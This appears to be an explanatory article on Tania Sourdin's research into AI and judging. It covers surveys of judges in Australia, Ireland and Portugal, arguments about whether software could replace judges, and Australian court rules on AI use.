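The weight of each criterion can vary. Privacy matters a good deal for a divorce app because the other party may know the user's passwords. Interoperability determines whether a court can accept the documents or somebody has to retype them. Fairness between the parties is not a separate criterion, so an evaluator would have to treat it as part of effectiveness. Otherwise, an app that settles disputes quickly on poor terms could score well.

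### China's smart courts

Changqing Shi, Sourdin and Li wrote about China's "smart courts" in a 2021 article in the *International Journal for Court Administration*. The reforms began by digitising court work. Later systems added big data, blockchain (a shared record that makes tampering easy to detect) and AI that advises judges or, in some forms, determines an outcome.

*Technology and Judges in Australia* (Sourdin, 2023) lists the aims of court technology as better access to justice, faster and cheaper resolution, and greater compliance with the results. Li told the podcast that Chinese judges have heavy workloads and that AI can help by drafting judgments. Sourdin added that some Chinese hearings take place entirely on smartphones, so the parties don't have to travel to court.

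Sourdin's first concern is how the law develops. Judges adapt it by explaining why an old rule should or should not apply to a new situation, but a system trained on past decisions may simply repeat them, along with their biases. If nobody can tell how the software reached its result, the losing party will struggle to challenge it. Sourdin also raised concerns about privacy and the independence of judges. Independence is a particular worry where the system that advises judges can also record how often they depart from its advice.

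### What Australian judges thought of technology

Sourdin then surveyed Australian judges as part of an international project that she led with Brian Barry of Technological University Dublin. The Australian survey finished at the end of 2022. The Australian Academy of Law contributed A$5,000. Some questions came from a British survey of judges' attitudes, and others from academics with advice from judges.

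Sourdin sought support from three heads of jurisdiction and chose a small number of higher courts so that the answers would be comparable. Invitations with a link to the online questionnaire were emailed to judges' associates (their legal assistants) or, in some cases, to a court registry. Fifty-three judges replied, most of them men and most with more than five years on the bench. She left out magistrates, who handle most of the routine work, and gave no response rate. Judges with strong views on technology may have been more likely to answer, and many respondents skipped some questions.

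All 48 judges who answered the question had access to online legal databases, both at court and remotely. Of the 53 judges, 47 had taken part in video hearings in the previous five years. Seventeen said their court's technology helped to create template decisions, and four said it nudged, alerted or corrected judges. Of 48 judges, 21 rated their case management software good or excellent, 11 called it poor and ten had none.

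Thirty of the 53 thought that video supported fair outcomes well or very well, and nine thought it did so badly. Even so, 29 preferred hearings in person, 24 preferred a mixture and nobody wanted hearings entirely online. In their comments, judges said video was cheap and convenient for managing cases and arguing points of law, but less suitable for witnesses and for appeals in which three judges sat in different places.

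Sourdin's survey of judges found practical obstacles to their use of technology. Half of them rated IT support for remote work as only adequate or poor. One wrote that judges received no technology training, and another that time pressure made education "very much a last priority". Thirteen of 48 said their workload was too high. About half wanted hands-on training, and 17 wanted to learn how AI might affect their work. The legal writer Richard Susskind has argued that judges resist technology because they prefer what they know, reject systems they have never used and fail to foresee how much these will improve, and Sourdin accepted that this may apply to some judges.

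The article contradicts itself on two of these obstacles. According to one passage, 33 of 49 judges had no courtroom Wi-Fi, but according to another, 33 did have it. The second is probably right, because Sourdin then expresses concern about the remaining third. She also reports that 31 of 50 judges said lawyers and litigants had no difficulty with remote services, but then breaks down the difficulties those 31 described. Presumably 31 did report problems, most often with sound and video quality.

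Forty-two of 48 judges thought digital technology had improved access to justice, though 28 of 46 said their court was not making the best use of the technology it had. Thirty-five of 51 expected technology to make their own work more effective, and only four disagreed. The judges were more troubled by having fewer in-person hearings than by technological change itself.

At most 10 percent thought technology might replace judges, whether asked about the next 10, 20 or 30 years. One of the 48 judges reported reviewing a decision made by AI, and seven didn't know whether they had. That uncertainty may be the most worrying result, since a judge who doesn't know that software made a decision can't ask how it did so. Nobody mentioned ChatGPT, which came out only in the last weeks of 2022, so the answers show what judges thought before they had much experience of AI that drafts text.

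### How do judges in Ireland and Portugal compare?

Barry and Rónán Kennedy of the University of Galway surveyed 55 Irish judges, almost a third of the country's judiciary, according to *Judges do not believe their jobs will be taken over* in The Irish Times. Casaleiro, Veiga and colleagues analysed replies from 258 Portuguese judges, about 13 percent of the total, in *Judicial Perceptions and Use of Technology* (2023). Portugal's judicial councils had emailed every judge working in the courts in April 2022.

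| | Australia | Ireland | Portugal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts covered | Higher courts only | District Court to Court of Appeal | All levels |
| Courtroom Wi-Fi | About 67% had it | 25% had none | 31% had it |
| Preferred type of hearing | 55% in person, 45% mixed | More chose in person than mixed | 76% in person, 23% mixed, 1% online |
| Could technology replace judges? | At most 10% thought so, even within 30 years | 88% said no within 10 years, 57% within 30 | Most said no within 10, 20 or 30 years |

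Irish judges were less sure about the longer term than Australian ones. Sourdin had suggested that magistrates might have answered differently from the higher-court judges she surveyed, and the Irish result fits that suggestion, since 62 percent of the sample sat in the two lower tiers. But most Portuguese judges rejected replacement even over 30 years, and three quarters of them sat in courts of first instance, so the level of court can't be the whole explanation.

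Sourdin told the podcast she thought European judges might accept innovation more readily because they join the bench soon after law school, while Australian judges usually arrive after a long career in practice. In the Portuguese results, about four in five of the judges who gave their age were under 55, yet the Portuguese judges liked online hearings less than the Australians did. Only 16 percent rated the technology in their hearings good or excellent, and 55 percent said their workload was too high. Poor equipment and lack of time seem to have mattered more than age, which supports Sourdin's account of what held Australian judges back.

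## What does she say about AI replacing judges?

Sourdin thinks that AI can take over part of a judge's work, probably starting with simple civil claims, and that courts therefore have to decide how much to hand over. She argued this in *Judge v Robot?* (2018), an article in the *UNSW Law Journal*, and has returned to the subject almost every year since. The Judicial Commission of New South Wales, which trains the state's judges, reprinted the article in its handbook for judicial officers.

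### The argument of "Judge v Robot?"

Judge AI is Sourdin's term for AI that carries out judicial tasks, especially adjudication. She starts from the premise that such a system is feasible for some cases. The program would ask the parties questions, build a description of the dispute, apply the relevant rules and produce a decision. Mexico already had a program, Expertius, that advised judges and clerks on whether somebody qualified for a pension. Researchers had also trained software on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and it predicted the results of cases with 79 percent accuracy on average. Sourdin also cited AI's success at the board game Go and in medical diagnosis, and concluded that more sophisticated Judge AI was probable within a decade.

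The human rights experiment is weaker support than it appears from the figure, because the software worked from judgments the court had already written. Judges who have reached a conclusion tend to describe the facts in a way that supports it. A court hearing a new claim has only the parties' competing accounts.

Sourdin's next premise is that courts are already building the systems an AI judge would need. An English proposal for civil claims under £25,000 had three stages. Software would help people understand their problem, then human facilitators would help them settle online, and finally a judge would decide, mostly on electronic documents. Replacing the judge with a program is a much smaller step once both sides send everything through a website.

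England also planned automatic online convictions, but dropped the idea in 2017. Sourdin and Cornes (2018), in *Do Judges Need to Be Human?*, blame a snap election, so the episode is weak evidence of whether the public would object in principle. A better clue comes from a Dutch website for separating couples, whose users were satisfied, though most still wanted a third party to check their agreement.

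Sourdin points out that even if AI can do some adjudication, judges also manage cases, help parties settle, run courts and explain the law in public. She wrote that people who believe AI can replace judges are "arguably missing the point".

This is a stronger reason to keep judges than to have them decide every claim. A court could keep a judge to manage its cases and speak to the public while software decided the claims, and the public learns almost nothing from a routine ruling on an unpaid bill. However, people with small claims often appear without a lawyer and need somebody to explain what is going on, so the cases Sourdin considers easiest to automate are among those where responsive judging can help most.

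### Authority, code, discretion and understanding

Sourdin identified four problems with letting a program decide, one of which is legal authority. Melissa Perry, a Federal Court judge, had asked who makes an automated decision: the programmer, the policymaker, the official or the system itself. Section 7C(2) of the Therapeutic Goods Act 1989, the federal law on medicines and medical devices, treats a computer program's decision as one made by the Secretary, the head of the health department. A company that receives a refusal can then hold an official responsible, even if that official never saw the file.

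Sourdin was unsure how courts would treat such a provision. Using one for judges would be even harder, because only courts may exercise federal judicial power. Michael Kirby, then a High Court judge, had argued in 1999 that people have a right to see a judge "struggling conscientiously, in public" with a case. Marilyn Warren, Victoria's chief justice, expected the public to accept online courts because few people attend hearings anyway, but an open courtroom can keep a judge careful even when nobody attends.

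Law is also hard to turn into code. Programmers rarely have legal training, and statutes depend on context, presumptions and earlier cases. The code needs constant updating but must also keep the old rules, because a court applies the law that was in force when the events happened. Sourdin and Cornes added that facts are probably even harder to code than rules. For example, a program that contains all of contract law may still be unable to determine which of two people is lying about a phone call.

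Discretion is another difficulty, because a program that turns fixed inputs into fixed outputs cannot easily consider community values or one person's unusual circumstances. Perry feared that legislators would respond by rewriting the law in black-and-white terms that computers could apply, making decisions easier to automate but some results unfair.

Finally, Sourdin drew on the philosopher John Searle, who argued that a program manipulates symbols without understanding what they mean. She inferred that it would be "some time" before computers could duplicate human thought. This is weaker than Searle's claim that no program could ever understand anything merely by running.

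### Are human judges any better?

Sourdin set these problems against the failings of human judges. She listed eight things that can influence a decision, including unconscious assumptions and the attractiveness of the people involved. She relied on a single study of 1,112 Israeli parole rulings by eight judges for three of them (food, the time of day and the number of decisions already made). In that study, the share of favourable rulings started each session at about 65 percent, fell almost to zero before a meal break and then recovered.

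Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, named Sourdin's article among the many works on AI and law that cited this "hungry judge" effect, and argued that nobody should rely on the effect. Two other researchers had found that cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without lawyers usually came at the end of a session, and they won 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for prisoners with lawyers.

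In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) then simulated a judge who never gets tired but won't start a case that would run past the break. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five. With six minutes left before lunch, this judge would hear a likely refusal but postpone a likely favourable ruling. Refusals would therefore be more common just before the break even if hunger had no effect.

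The dispute is still open. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found a "similar, though weaker" pattern in new data from the same setting in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. The pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers, and they saw little sign that judges were aiming for sessions of a certain length. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study, so they had a reason to defend it. Some effect may be real, but the fall to almost zero is not a safe basis for policy.

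Sourdin had cautioned that the extent of these influences on judges was unknown, and her premise doesn't depend on the parole study. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews experiments in which judges and jurors showed several biases, including anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number.

But Sourdin also said that human bias does not make software fair. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a risk score generally cannot mean the same thing for both groups and also produce false alarms at the same rate in each. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, even with a better model.

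### Which objections have survived better AI?

In 2018 Sourdin was describing programs that followed hand-written rules or found patterns in past cases. Large language models have since removed much of the coding problem, because they can read a statute in ordinary English and apply it to facts that people describe in their own words. They can also weigh open-ended factors and give reasons, so they can now technically exercise discretion. Sourdin warned that machine learning might fail on a case unlike any earlier one, but that limit has weakened considerably.

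She underestimated how quickly AI would learn to write. In her 2021 book, published the year before ChatGPT came out, she thought coherent, polished text was probably years away, according to Ihedioha (2024), who reviewed the book for the journal *Law, Technology and Humans*.

In *Justice in a Changing World* (2025), High Court judge Michelle Gordon described reading dozens of articles, speeches and other sources over several days, then giving them to an AI tool. It produced a clear and accurate summary in seconds and drafted an abstract for her speech, but it missed some nuances. She could correct these because she had already done the reading. Invented cases remain a risk, although newer models produce fewer of them.

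Other objections would apply even to a perfect model. Bennett Moses (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, compares judging to an election. Even if opinion polls could predict every result, people would not want polls to replace voting, because it matters that voters make the choice. She argues that predicting or imitating a judgment is likewise different from exercising judgment. She adds that judges should be in touch with the community's morality and subject to the law they apply. A judge who could one day be tried under that law has a reason to avoid arbitrary rulings, but a program has nothing comparable at stake.

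The election comparison is persuasive for a constitutional case or a prison sentence, but less so for an undisputed debt, where the creditor mostly wants a correct answer soon.

The Victorian Law Reform Commission's consultation paper *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria's Courts and Tribunals* sets out further requirements that depend more on institutions than on ability. Judges must give adequate reasons, work in the open and be independent of outside power, including commercial interests. A Wisconsin case that Gordon discusses shows how software can make these requirements hard to meet. A court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering a risk score from a company's software. The company kept its method secret, so neither Loomis nor the sentencing judge could examine it.

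### One small claim decided three ways

The human's role can vary widely. In an invented example, Priya, a tiler, sues Daniel for A$4,000 for work on his bathroom. Daniel proves that some tiles cracked and would cost A$500 to replace. He also shows a text in which Priya offers him A$1,000 off.

- **A judge with AI research help.** The judge hears both sides and uses AI to find earlier cases about defective work. Asked about the message, Priya explains that the discount depended on Daniel paying within a week, and he admits he didn't. The judge awards her A$3,500. The main danger is a wrong or invented precedent, which the judge can catch by looking up the case.
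- **A judge reviewing an AI draft.** The AI reads the file, takes the message at face value and drafts an award of A$2,500. A judge who questions Priya will correct it. One with 40 drafts to approve that day may simply sign, because nothing in a well-written draft draws attention to a question that nobody asked.
- **AI with an appeal to a human.** The AI awards A$2,500, and Priya has to decide whether the missing A$1,000 is worth a fee and another day off work. Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, but only ten of the people affected appeal. Even if the judge corrects all ten, 40 mistakes will stand.

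Sourdin calls the first two arrangements supportive Judge AI, as opposed to Judge AI proper. Bennett Moses borrows these terms but treats the difference as a scale. In her view, a judge who trusts the software's output without understanding how it works is very close to Judge AI. An appeal also protects people better if the judge hears the whole dispute again rather than only looking for legal errors.

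The best evidence on how judges respond to such advice comes from criminal cases in the United States. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a randomised trial in which some judges received a score for the risk that a defendant would reoffend or miss court. Those judges followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time, but made errors about reoffending at much the same rate as judges without the score. The two reviewers found no sign of over-reliance in the research so far. This is mildly reassuring, but a judge can ignore a score more easily than find a gap in several pages of fluent reasoning.

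### From replacing judges to regulating the technology

In 2020, Sourdin told the annual conference of the International Bar Association that judges in the lower courts were "likely to be phased out", according to the University of Newcastle's *Robots don black cap for lower court judges*. She thought this unlikely in family and criminal cases, although she expected AI to play a growing part there. She expected simple civil cases to come first, particularly very simple contract disputes and possibly personal injury claims, whereas others had suggested starting with regulatory areas such as tax.

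The forecast went further than her earlier work. In 2018 she thought AI was more likely to support judges than to replace them, and she and Cornes insisted that a judge is not merely a data processor. The forecast is also hard to test because it had no date.

She was more cautious in her book, *Judges, Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It has chapters on access to justice, judicial independence and ethics, and one on whether the future holds "judge v robot or judge and cobot", a cobot being a machine that works alongside a person. Ihedioha reports that Sourdin expected supportive AI to give only limited help with lower-level decisions, mainly while courts gather information. She also wanted judges to help redesign the system, and doubted that a judge with no interest in the technology would ever trust it.

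From 2023 she wrote more about how law might limit these systems. That year she published an article on constitutional issues with Judge AI. She also wrote about the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, in *An Ethical Perspective in the Judicial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Sourdin, Li and Brown, 2023). Sourdin, Li and Brown distinguish countries where judges already have AI tools at various stages of a case from those taking steps towards having more of them.

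In 2024 she published a chapter on regulating Judge AI and the article "Replacing, Supporting or Enhancing Judges?". The University of Newcastle also lists a chapter that she co-authored with ChatGPT on how AI in 2050 might judge our age's environmental record. In 2025 she published two more chapters, "Judging the Robot Judge" with E. Sourdin Brown and "AI and the Independence of Judges" with C. Kuszelyk.

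The main change is in her emphasis. In 2018 she spent much of her time on whether a machine could judge at all, whereas her later work deals with constitutions, regulation and independence. She wrote about enhancing judges from the beginning, and "Judge v Robot?" even considered judges with computer circuits in their bodies. She has also told the University of Newcastle that people wrongly see AI as separate from humans, who will increasingly use it to enhance themselves.

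### Reviewers and opponents

The publisher of the 2021 book quotes three admirers. Ian Freckelton, a barrister, wrote that Sourdin sees technology "not as a replacement for judges but as an aid", which fits the book better than it fits her forecast of the year before. Kirby praised her for questioning the status quo while recognising the limits of change. John Zeleznikow called the book a "comprehensive excellent study", but his praise counts for less because he has co-written articles with her on driverless cars, as recently as 2021. Ihedioha, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, admired the book's clear structure and wide reading and highly recommended it.

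Chatziathanasiou's criticism is the most damaging because it concerns evidence that Sourdin used. He also warns that making courts look worse than they are can weaken public trust in them. Ceresa Gastaldo (2024), in *The automaton-judge*, criticises the wider enthusiasm for AI judges as nostalgia for an old ideal of mechanical decisions, free of subjectivity. This is a good argument against anyone who expects software to find the one right answer, but it is weaker against Sourdin, who expects AI to spread largely because it is quick and cheap, and who worries that governments will overlook what human judges add.

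### What do Australian courts allow?

Australian courts have accepted AI as an aid, but their published rules deal mainly with its use by people who appear before them. On 28 March 2025 the Federal Court said it expected parties and lawyers to disclose their use of AI if a judge or registrar required them to, according to Hearsay (2025), the Queensland bar's journal. The Supreme Court of New South Wales has a practice note on generative AI. Guidelines from Victoria's Supreme and County Courts encourage people without lawyers to disclose that they have used AI.

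Gordon said in October 2025 that many judicial officers also used AI for research, for instance to find a case when they remembered the facts but not the name. She supported this as long as judges kept oversight and exercised their own judgment. British guidance from 2023 did not recommend AI for legal research, and the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal has banned its use for writing decisions or analysing evidence. Brazil's courts, which have a backlog of more than 76 million cases, have developed over 140 AI tools since 2019, including some that help draft decisions.

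Sourdin predicted in 2018 that capable Judge AI would arrive within a decade, and as a prediction about technology, that has held up well. Her 2020 forecast was about people's jobs, and the Australian rules and speeches of 2025 and 2026 suggest that judges will use AI rather than be phased out.

She also expected AI to spread in tribunals before it spread in courts, and Australia's system allows for that. In a 2026 speech, the president of the Administrative Review Tribunal, which succeeded the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, explained that Australia has no uniform approach to AI because each court and tribunal makes its own rules. The chief justices published a new edition of their guide to judicial conduct in March 2026, but their council has no statutory power. A single tribunal could therefore go much further than the others in using AI, if its legislation allowed a program to decide.
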